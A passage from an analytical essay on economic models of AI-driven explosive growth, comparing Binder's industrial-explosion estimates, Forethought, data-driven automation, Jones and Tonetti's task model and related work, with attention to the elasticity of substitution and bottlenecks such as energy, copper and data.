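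| Assumptions, added one at a time | Doubling time in years, plants run as now | Doubling time in years, plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and compute replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

If robots and compute cost ten times as much, the doubling times in the second row rise to 2.1 and 1.5 years. The effect is modest because robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4 per cent of output in the fast-growing economy, and data centres 0.5 per cent. Construction and machinery make up 37 per cent, compared with 6 per cent today. Similar calculations with free labour for 16 rich countries, including the United States, give doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years.

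Today's economy makes too few machines and metals to start growing at this rate. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition with 71 sectors and keeps consumption at or above its present level. Energy output, his preferred measure of the economy's size, first doubles after 2.4 years if plants run day and night, or 4.3 years if they run as now. Even with plants running day and night, the first doubling takes 4.3 years if new capital takes half a year to come into use and people save half of output. The second doubling then takes another 2.3 years. Dismantling existing buildings and machines for reuse saves a few months at most, because most are in use or, like houses, of little help in building factories.

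The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets production methods change. Robots and compute would do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of the present wage, so firms would choose methods that use more labour and less of other equipment. The size of this shift depends on σ between labour and capital. The shift and other changes, such as doing without offices and building cheaper machines that wear out sooner, cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Binder warns that the estimates of σ come from small changes in wages, while he applies them to a collapse in the cost of labour. An error in σ would change the speed of growth here but would not create a ceiling.

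### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar doubling time from much simpler calculations. It divides the process into three stages:

- AI directs human workers. More productive workers, better-run firms and a move from office work to manual work together raise physical output about tenfold.
- Robots take over physical work, including the building of more robots.
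- Very small machines build almost anything, and their number might double in days or weeks. This guess comes from how fast fruit flies and rats multiply, not from a design for such a machine.

Forethought estimates the first doubling time of self-building robots in two ways. US manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI could cut this to a year or less. The second estimate starts with a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, and so pays for itself in five months. The need to quickly build new factories raises this doubling time to one or two years, and savings on human planning bring it back to about one.

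Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, so its agreement with Binder's result does not independently confirm that result. Forethought also gives the initial doubling time as "a few years" in one place and about one year in others.

Robots would also become cheaper as factories gained experience. Forethought expects their number to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, the figure Forethought gives for the whole economy, and each of the first three takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the next three take nine months. The total never exceeds six years, however many doublings follow. This is explosive growth with r = 1/3, where r is the percentage gain in productivity when all reproducible inputs grow by 1 per cent.

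Experience curves are uncertain evidence for such a fast process. They come from industries where production and research grew together over decades, so some of the fall in costs may be due to research, which might not speed up even if production doubled every few months.

### Energy, minerals and land

Physical limits are a common objection to these forecasts. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (technosphere.blog, 2025) argues that more efficient machines lead people to use more of them, so energy use keeps rising and thermodynamics rules out explosive growth.

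The limit may still be far away. According to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold. That is between eleven and twelve doublings, so an economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach the limit in less than twelve years, though it would have changed enormously by then. Solar power in space could raise the limit another billionfold.

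Oil would run short much sooner. Binder estimates that about 1,500 billion barrels remain, and that building the capital for an economy twice today's size would take 700 to 1,000 billion. An economy five times today's size would need more oil than remains. At costs projected for 2030, switching entirely to electricity would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.4 with nuclear power, or 1.5 with solar power and four hours of battery storage. A commenter on a forum copy of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objects that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agrees. In a later article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one.

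Copper is probably the scarcest of the metals that industry uses in bulk. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy's capital means mining as much again as in all of history. Binder estimates that copper mines would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne if the economy doubled in size, and 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold. By then, ores would be close to the grade below which copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

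Before that point, more expensive copper hardly slows growth, because mining is a small part of the economy. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much capital, the doubling time would rise by only about a week. For larger economies, the elasticity of substitution between copper and aluminium matters more. Aluminium is abundant, and an aluminium cable that carries the same current as a copper one has 1.6 times the cross-section and half the weight, so the two metals are good substitutes in most wiring.

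These calculations omit land because Binder counts only equipment and structures as capital. With Trammell and Korinek's figures and σ = 0.5, land and other natural resources stop growth from accelerating once the other inputs have grown 9.5-fold. An economy that doubled every year would reach that point in just over three years. The British case in *Explosive growth from substitution* shows that an economy can become less dependent on land, but Britain needed new technology to do so.

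### Time, chips and the last human tasks

No factory can produce time. Suppose each unit of capital produces a units of new capital a year, and new capital starts working after a delay of T years. The growth rate, g, then satisfies

g = a × e^(−g × T)

With a = 0.8, capital doubles every 0.9 years with no delay, every 1.2 years with a six-month delay, and every 1.8 years with a two-year delay. Doubling a to 1.6 halves the doubling time if there is no delay, but with a two-year delay the doubling time falls only from 1.8 to 1.3 years. Better machinery is therefore a poor substitute for faster construction once growth is rapid. Binder assumes that robots could finish most factories in three to six months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

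Another commenter expects advanced chip production to be the hardest thing to double every year. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could afford to invest heavily in making more. But he accepts that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of his sectors.

A serious weakness of the method is that its tables measure output in dollars, so a dollar's worth of ordinary chips counts the same as a dollar's worth of advanced ones. The method treats products within a sector as perfect substitutes and products from different sectors as not substitutable at all. Using fewer, broader sectors does not seem to exaggerate growth in general, since the growth rate with free labour is slightly lower with 71 sectors than with 398. But this comparison can't show whether grouping advanced chips with other products exaggerates growth, because advanced chips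 have no sector of their own in either version.

Binder's estimates also assume that robots can do all the physical work. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers from the other tasks could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold, or just over four doublings, before labour ran short. This assumes that almost anyone can do the remaining work. If only one worker in ten could, production could at most double. Binder expects AI to have learned the last tasks by the time they would limit growth, whereas Jones and Tonetti expect such weak links to keep any acceleration slow.

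A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables can show how fast factories could multiply once robots run them, but not whether robots will acquire the skills to run them. Binder assumes that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, so his model doesn't require real-world data.

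### Data as a by-product of work

*Data-Driven Automation*, the model by Farboodi and colleagues, deals with this missing input. Machine productivity in a task again depends on data raised to the power η, and doing the task produces more of that data:

data for task i = initial data + everything produced so far in task i

Work by both people and machines counts, and data never wears out. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), on η, on whether data from one task spills over to others, and on whether the economy can build more machines.

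First suppose the number of machines is fixed and data does not spill over. If σ ≤ 1/η, machines eventually take over almost all tasks. For η = 0.2 the threshold is 5, so every economy with complementary tasks (σ < 1) is below it. When tasks are complements, buyers still want the tasks that have little data, so the economy keeps doing them and producing data about them.

If σ is above 1/η and tasks differ enough in how well they turn data into skill, automation stops before it is complete. Machines concentrate on the tasks with the most data, which then gain even more, while people keep doing the rest. But if data from every task can spill over to every other task, directly or through a chain of related tasks, automation becomes complete in the long run at any σ. Farboodi and colleagues illustrate the cases below and above 1/η with σ values of 0.5 and 5.5, setting η at 0.2, but they do not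 estimate σ.

Even complete automation arrives very slowly when the number of machines is fixed. In the long run, the economy produces similar amounts of each task, up to a constant factor, so

machine productivity × machines ≈ human productivity × workers ÷ share of tasks done by people

When machine productivity doubles, the share of tasks done by people halves. But productivity rises slowly because of diminishing returns to data, and after a time t the share is proportional to

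t^(−η/(1 − η))

With η = 0.2, the exponent is −1/4, so each halving of the share takes 15 times as long as the time already passed. If people did 10 per cent of tasks after ten years, they would still do 5 per cent after 160. The exponent does not depend on σ, so below the threshold the elasticity has no effect on the long-run pace.

In the version of the model that lets the economy build more machines, however, output becomes infinite in finite time even if tasks are strong complements. This version treats all tasks alike and has no spillovers. Machines and data grow together, and a 1 per cent increase in both raises output by 1 + η per cent, so r equals η.

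How soon output becomes infinite depends on η. If growth starts at 10 per cent a year and nothing wears out, it takes 1/(0.1 × η) years, which is 50 years at η = 0.2 and 200 years at η = 0.05. The range that Jones and Tonetti suggested for data in general includes 0.05. So unless someone measures η for physical tasks, we can infer little about the next few decades from the result that growth is explosive.

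Wages rise at first but then stagnate if σ ≤ 1/η, with or without capital accumulation. More productive machines make the remaining human work more valuable, but they also crowd workers into fewer tasks, and in the long run the two effects cancel out. If σ > 1/η, people keep some tasks permanently and wages rise without limit. Complementarity hurts workers in the long run in this model because it directs work, and therefore data, towards the tasks that machines have not yet learned. In most settings, it protects workers when a rival input becomes plentiful.

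### Would robots produce enough data?

Working robots accumulate recordings quickly. A robot running non-stop records 8,760 hours a year, so 57 robots could match Generalist AI's half a million hours in one year. But a warehouse fleet mostly records warehouse work, which may teach it little about changing a bandage.

Farboodi and colleagues study this problem with a core of data-rich tasks and a periphery that still depends on people. The core attracts machines, so robots must reach a certain productivity in the periphery before it pays to use them there. That required productivity is proportional to

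(machine productivity in the core)^((σ − 1)/σ)

At σ = 2, doubling productivity in the core raises the requirement by 41 per cent, so better warehouse robots delay the arrival of nursing robots. At σ = 0.5, the same improvement halves the requirement, because warehouse work becomes so cheap that the economy can spare machines for tasks they do badly.

Data is likely to be scarcer in robotics than in the model. In the model, every firm can use all the data. If ten equal firms kept their recordings to themselves, each firm's machines would be 37 per cent less productive at η = 0.2. The model also treats ordinary human work as a source of useful training data, but a nurse who changes a bandage leaves no record of the forces involved unless she wears sensors. Farboodi and colleagues regard the early lack of data as a temporary problem that paid human labelling can solve. For physical work, that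 would also mean paying people to wear sensors or operate robots remotely.

### What the economy can make quickly, slowly or not at all

How much σ matters depends on how much more slowly the scarce input grows. The table shows output after ten years if robots double every year and have the same weight as one other input.

| How fast the other input grows | Possible examples | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 |
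|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | ordinary machinery, records of work robots already do | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Doubles every two years | power plants, advanced chips, records of work robots are still learning | 62 | 181 |
| Stays fixed | land, workers for tasks only people can do | 2 | 32 |

When inputs grow as fast as robots, σ does not affect output in this example, although it still affects how much growth speeds up when one of them becomes cheaper. When inputs grow more slowly, σ over a few years, while existing machines and methods are hard to change, determines how far output can outgrow them. For inputs the economy cannot make, the long-run σ between them and everything else determines whether output has a ceiling.

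Real-world data can belong in any of these rows. Before robots can do a task, data on it grows only as fast as people can collect it. Once robots do the task commercially, the data can grow as fast as the fleet. For a rare event, such as a particular kind of industrial accident, the supply of data may hardly grow however many robots there are.

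## What do calibrated growth models find?

Calibrated growth models simulate the future using parameters that match historical data, rather than assumed growth rates like those in the last table. Their results differ widely. In one simulation by Jones and Tonetti, income per head grows by a little over 2 per cent in 2040, and in another by nearly 10 per cent, although both use the same σ. How fast machines take over tasks explains most of this gap and much of the wider disagreement about the next few decades. None of the models in this section treats real-world data as a separate input.

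### A model that automates both goods and ideas

Jones and Tonetti's simulations extend the task model and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3. New ideas make machines much more productive and people slightly more productive. The economy spends part of its output on research, so automation lowers the cost of producing ideas as well as goods. The additional ideas improve machines further, and machines take over more tasks.

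The historical half of the paper explains why this loop matters. A firm automates a task once a machine costs no more than a person, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the person would have. In US private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra capital and labour do not explain) would have been lost.

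The projections assume that the population grows by 1 per cent a year and the economy invests 20 per cent of its output in capital. They also assume that ideas become harder to find, so a 1 per cent rise in research spending eventually raises the stock of ideas by only a third of a per cent. The model is run at two speeds.

| | Past trends continue | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
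|---|---|---|
| Machine progress relative to people's | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth in income per head, at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Long run | 19% a year in the baseline | infinite income shortly before 2060 |

The 2.5 per cent figure looks slightly too low. In the same simulation, income in 2060 is 13 per cent above its old trend, which requires an average of 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year over 40 years. If growth rises steadily from 2 per cent in 2020, it must already be about 2.6 per cent in 2060. With either figure, the acceleration would be hard to notice in a single decade.

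The date in the last column depends on when the simulation begins. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent and reaches infinite income after about 40 years. If the economy switched to this path in 2026 instead, it would reach infinite income in the mid-2060s.

The comparison with the computer industry is also inexact, because the simulation reproduces only that industry's fast-improving machines. Total factor productivity in the industry grew by 12.8 per cent a year between 1987 and 2017. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, halting automation in 1987 would have eliminated at least 20 per cent of that growth. Much of the rest may have come from better products or other improvements.

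These numbers are still changing. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti put income 19 per cent above trend by 2060, and the feedback from automation to ideas was strong enough for growth to explode even if past trends continued. In the March version, the feedback is slightly too weak for that. In newer simulations that Jones presented in May, income is 15 per cent above the old trend by 2060 if past trends continue, and growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in the scenario with computer-industry speed.

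### How much depends on σ

Jones and Tonetti vary σ in their historical accounting and in their estimates of one-off gains from automation. In the accounting, freezing automation in 1950 would have cost at least 57 per cent of productivity growth with σ = 0.1, and 134 per cent with σ = 0.5, so productivity would have fallen. They do not repeat the future simulations at other values, but one of their formulas shows roughly what would happen. It measures the strength of the feedback loop:

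Φ ≈ [growth in people's productivity + automation rate/(1 − σ)] ÷ output growth

People's productivity at a given task grows by 0.5 per cent a year and output by 3 per cent. If Φ is above 1, each round of the loop is proportionally larger than the last and growth explodes. If Φ is below 1, growth per head settles at

long-run growth = population growth × Φ/(1 − Φ)

The next table applies the formula to other elasticities. Its first column halves the automation rate that Jones and Tonetti measured for private business.

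| σ | Φ at 0.85% automation a year | Φ at 1.7% (past trends) | Φ at 4% (computer industry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.6 |

On past trends, the baseline is just below the threshold of 1. The approximate formula gives 0.98 and the paper's full formula gives 0.95, but a σ of about 0.32 would raise the approximate value above 1. Nobody can measure an elasticity between tasks that precisely. The long-run growth rate of 19 per cent is just as sensitive to σ, since the same formula gives 7 per cent at σ = 0.2 and 4 per cent at σ = 0.1.

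Crossing the threshold would change little in the next few decades, though. Jones and Tonetti approximate the time until income becomes infinite as 1/[(Φ − 1) × initial growth]. With σ = 0.5 and past trends, that is about 170 years. The formula underestimates the time, giving 23 years for the computer-industry case, where the full model takes about 40.

The table also shows that a higher σ has the same effect on Φ as faster automation, because only the ratio of the automation rate to 1 − σ enters the formula. Automation at its past pace with σ = 0.7 gives the same Φ as automation at the computer industry's pace with σ = 0.3. Economists could therefore agree on Φ but disagree on both σ and the automation rate.

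For the range of σ that economists usually consider, the formula does not support Bayesian Investor's argument that Jones's slow growth comes almost entirely from the elasticity rather than the automation rate. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 at the past automation rate increases Φ by a third, while moving from the past rate to the computer-industry rate doubles it. The elasticity matters more than the automation rate only if it could be close to 1.

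Bayesian Investor also reports that the newer version of the model uses σ = 0.2. If so, the change in elasticity can't explain why projected growth in 2040 rose from nearly 10 per cent in March to 13 per cent in May, because a lower σ weakens the feedback. Jones and Tonetti must have changed something else, such as how fast machines improve.

### Asking ChatGPT how much work machines do

Jones and Tonetti estimated the automation rate by querying ChatGPT. They asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list tasks that people could in principle perform, then had a language model estimate what share of each task machines did in each decade. The average of these estimates gives the share of tasks automated. For private business, this rises from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, so the share left to people falls by 1.7 per cent a year.

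The January version calls this method the paper's key "weak link". Language models are good at summarising scattered histories of technology, but the answer depends on how someone divides work into tasks. For example, "manage the factory" could be one task or fifty. In the published instructions, the prompt for the car industry also mistakenly refers to the fraction of farms that have automated each task. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to obtain standard errors.

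Repeating the exercise would show how consistent ChatGPT is but not reveal an error it makes every time. Every task on the car-industry list had to exist in 1950, for example, and the model treats new kinds of work, such as entering data into a spreadsheet, as new ways of doing old tasks. If people also keep acquiring new tasks, the list overstates how quickly their share of work falls.

Overestimating the automation rate would affect the results a great deal. When Jones and Tonetti halve the rate, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and in software it becomes negative. In the approximate formula, Φ falls to 0.57 and long-run growth falls to 1.3 per cent a year, which is slower than today. Halving the automation rate weakens the feedback more than lowering σ from 0.3 to 0.1 does.

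### What AI itself would change

In January's version, income was only 4 per cent above trend by 2040. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) starts his critique from this result. He argues that the model contains little specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognised its components ten years ago.

One of his objections is that a single stock of ideas in the model improves machines at every task, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim their research at bottlenecks. If electricians' wages keep rising because no machine can rewire a house, a robot that can do it becomes more valuable every year. Research aimed at such tasks would raise the automation rate just where the model predicts it will be slow, but it might not succeed. Jones points out in his slides that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since a 2005 race organised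 by DARPA, the US military research agency, despite an obvious market.

Coey also doubts that research will work as before, since AI can search earlier work and combine its ideas. Jones and Tonetti use an exponent of −2 for the effect of past ideas on new ones. With an exponent of −1 and their other parameters unchanged, Φ on past trends would rise from 0.95 to 1.43. That would make growth explosive without any change in σ, but nobody has yet measured this exponent for research done with AI.

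His proposal to add digital workers changes less than it might seem, because machines in the model are already perfect substitutes for people in any task they can do. A separate stock of digital workers would add speed, because the number of AI systems can grow much faster than the stock of buildings and machinery. The distinction between AI systems and physical capital also matters for robots, but Jones and Tonetti assume a single stock of capital that firms can move freely between automated tasks, as if a server used for accounting could be switched to lifting boxes. Their σ of 0.3 is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and the model does not specify one between compute and robots.

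A shortage of equipment would make the computer-industry scenario much slower. The scenario requires machines to improve as fast in warehouses and on building sites as in chip design. Suppose instead that spending on machines is at first split equally between digital tasks, where machines gain 9.5 points a year on people, and physical tasks, where they gain 3.6. At σ = 0.3, spending shifts towards the physical tasks, so average machine progress falls from 6.6 points a year to 5.4 after 20 years and 4.3 after 50.

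### A feedback loop within software research

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) study the self-improvement that Coey finds missing. They calculate that fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the rest of the economy would lead to a singularity within six years. The six years begin once AI does all software research, so the result does not predict a date.

Davidson and colleagues' result looks incompatible with Jones and Tonetti's because the two calculations cover different effects of software. Jones and Tonetti treat software as a product with a 2 per cent share of the economy and hold all other technology fixed. They calculate that infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent at σ = 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent at σ = 0.3. Davidson and colleagues study how better software affects the next round of research. A small industry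 can have a large effect on growth if its output improves the methods of every other industry.

They also find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation is fast enough. The task model shows what "fast enough" means. To keep machines' share of costs constant as they do more work, the share of tasks left to people has to shrink in proportion to

(machine work ÷ human work)^(−(1 − σ))

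For each tenfold increase in machine work, the human share of tasks must therefore fall 3.2-fold at σ = 0.5 and fivefold at σ = 0.3. In this calculation, the explosion can still happen at a lower elasticity, but it requires faster automation.

This condition may be hard to meet in AI research. If experiments near the frontier are a separate task that needs scarce chips, adding more AI researchers cannot automate that task, and the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates applies in full. Rapid software improvement also doesn't by itself provide the motors that factories need or the recordings of wet cardboard boxes that robots need.

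### Compute, capital and data in two other models

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity and assume that technical progress automates increasingly complex ones. If task complexity has no upper limit and there are enough very complex tasks, people always have work and wages can rise indefinitely. If complexity is limited, machines eventually do every task and wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces capital accumulation and too many workers compete for the remaining tasks.

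Their model helps to explain Jones and Tonetti's steady automation rate. If each doubling of machine capability automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks, exponential progress in machines removes a constant percentage of human tasks every year. According to ChatGPT, this happened in the past. A limit to complexity would end that pattern abruptly, and the end would be hard to predict from a graph of past automation.

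Korinek and Suh model physical capital as a single stock that substitutes for labour in automated tasks. They also consider a fixed factor, which holds back growth and worsens the fall in wages. They do not model data, but a fixed stock of recordings would act in the same way.

Epoch AI's *GATE* gives compute a much larger role. Investment in chips and software raises the amount of effective compute, which determines how many tasks AI can do. The rest of the economy has its own capital, and adjustment costs make it expensive to build either kind quickly. *GATE* comes closer than the other models to separating compute from equipment, but it assumes that a task can be automated once there is enough compute, even if recordings of the task are scarce. This simplification is reasonable for translation but poor for physical tasks such as changing a bandage.

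| Model | Inputs | σ between tasks | Reproducible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past trends | labour, one stock of capital, ideas | 0.3 | capital, ideas | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry speed | labour, one stock of capital, ideas | 0.3 | capital, ideas | infinite income around 2060 |
| Davidson and colleagues | research in software and in other sectors | bottlenecks in one variant | software and other technology | singularity within six years of automating software research |
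| Korinek and Suh | labour, one stock of capital | below 1 | capital | depends on whether task complexity has a limit |
| *GATE* | labour, compute, other capital | below 1 | compute, software, other capital | explosive growth possible |

Whole models differ in several assumptions at once, so comparing them cannot show which assumption is responsible for a difference in results. Changing one assumption at a time is more informative. The last row of the next table uses the earlier result from "Data-Driven Automation".

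| Source of the difference | What changes | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| σ | from 0.1 to 0.5 between tasks, on past trends | long-run growth of 4% a year becomes an explosion, but one more than 150 years away |
| Speed of automation | from past trends to computer-industry speed, at σ = 0.3 | growth in 2040 rises from a little over 2% to nearly 10% |
| Last tasks | people keep 3% of tasks for ever, on past trends | no visible difference for 75 years, after which growth eventually falls towards 0.5% |
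| Equipment | physical tasks improve at the old speed, at σ = 0.3 | machine progress after 20 years is 5.4 points a year instead of 9.5 |
| Data | returns to data (η) of 0.05 instead of 0.2 | explosion after 200 years instead of 50 |

### Do the last tasks explain the disagreement?

The dispute is commonly described as one between economists, who expect some tasks to stay with people, and AI forecasters, who expect machines to take over all of them, and this is partly true. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that seem likely to need people for several decades, including calming a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to exceed human productivity by about 2030 in whichever of these tasks economic growth requires.

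Jones and Tonetti tested how much the last tasks left to people matter. They simulated an economy in which people keep 3 per cent of tasks for ever, one in which the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and one in which machines eventually do everything. If past trends continue, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. At computer-industry speed, they diverge sooner, and the difference determines whether income becomes infinite before 2060. But growth is already nearly 10 per cent by 2040, so disagreement about the last tasks can't explain why one forecaster expects 2 per cent growth that year and another expects 10 per cent.

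Tasks that only people can ever do also leave more room for growth than the term "weak link" suggests. According to the ChatGPT estimates, people did 19 per cent of tasks in 2023. If unlimited machines did all but 3 per cent of tasks, and everyone moved to the remaining ones, the model's formulas imply that output per head would rise about 18-fold at σ = 0.3. That is enough for 30 years of growth at 10 per cent a year. Most of the gain comes from having six times as many people on each remaining task. If nobody moved, output per head would rise only 2.8-fold. The gain therefore depends heavily on whether workers can switch to the remaining tasks, for example whether former accountants can look after patients with dementia.

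Jones writes that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of the weak links. In his model with Tonetti, however, growth depends mainly on how quickly the human share shrinks, not on its current size. When machines are plentiful, cutting the share from 20 to 10 per cent multiplies output by the same factor as cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent.

The two sides disagree widely on speed. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 and robots that can do general work as well as a typical person around 2030. If the human share of tasks fell from 19 per cent in 2023 to 1 per cent in 2030, it would shrink by about 34 per cent a year, roughly 20 times as fast as on past trends. In the task model of Aghion and colleagues, output is proportional to (human share)^(−1/(1 − σ)), so output would grow by about 82 per cent a year at σ = 0.3 and by 52 per cent even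 at σ = 0. His claim that σ stops mattering once people no longer limit output is therefore right about σ between human and machine tasks.

However, that formula assumes machines are plentiful. In Binder's input–output estimates, energy output first doubles after 2.4 to 4.3 years, equivalent to growth of 17 to 33 per cent a year. With automation this fast, the supply of equipment would limit growth before the remaining human tasks did.

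Bayesian Investor also argues that robot software needs only more compute and data, not new insights, and that progress in cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones. The experiments on simulated training give mixed support for this, since the method works well for walking but less well for handling unfamiliar objects. For machines to take over dementia care by 2030, someone would first have to record a great deal of it. The relevant elasticity is then between those recordings and compute, and none of these models includes it.
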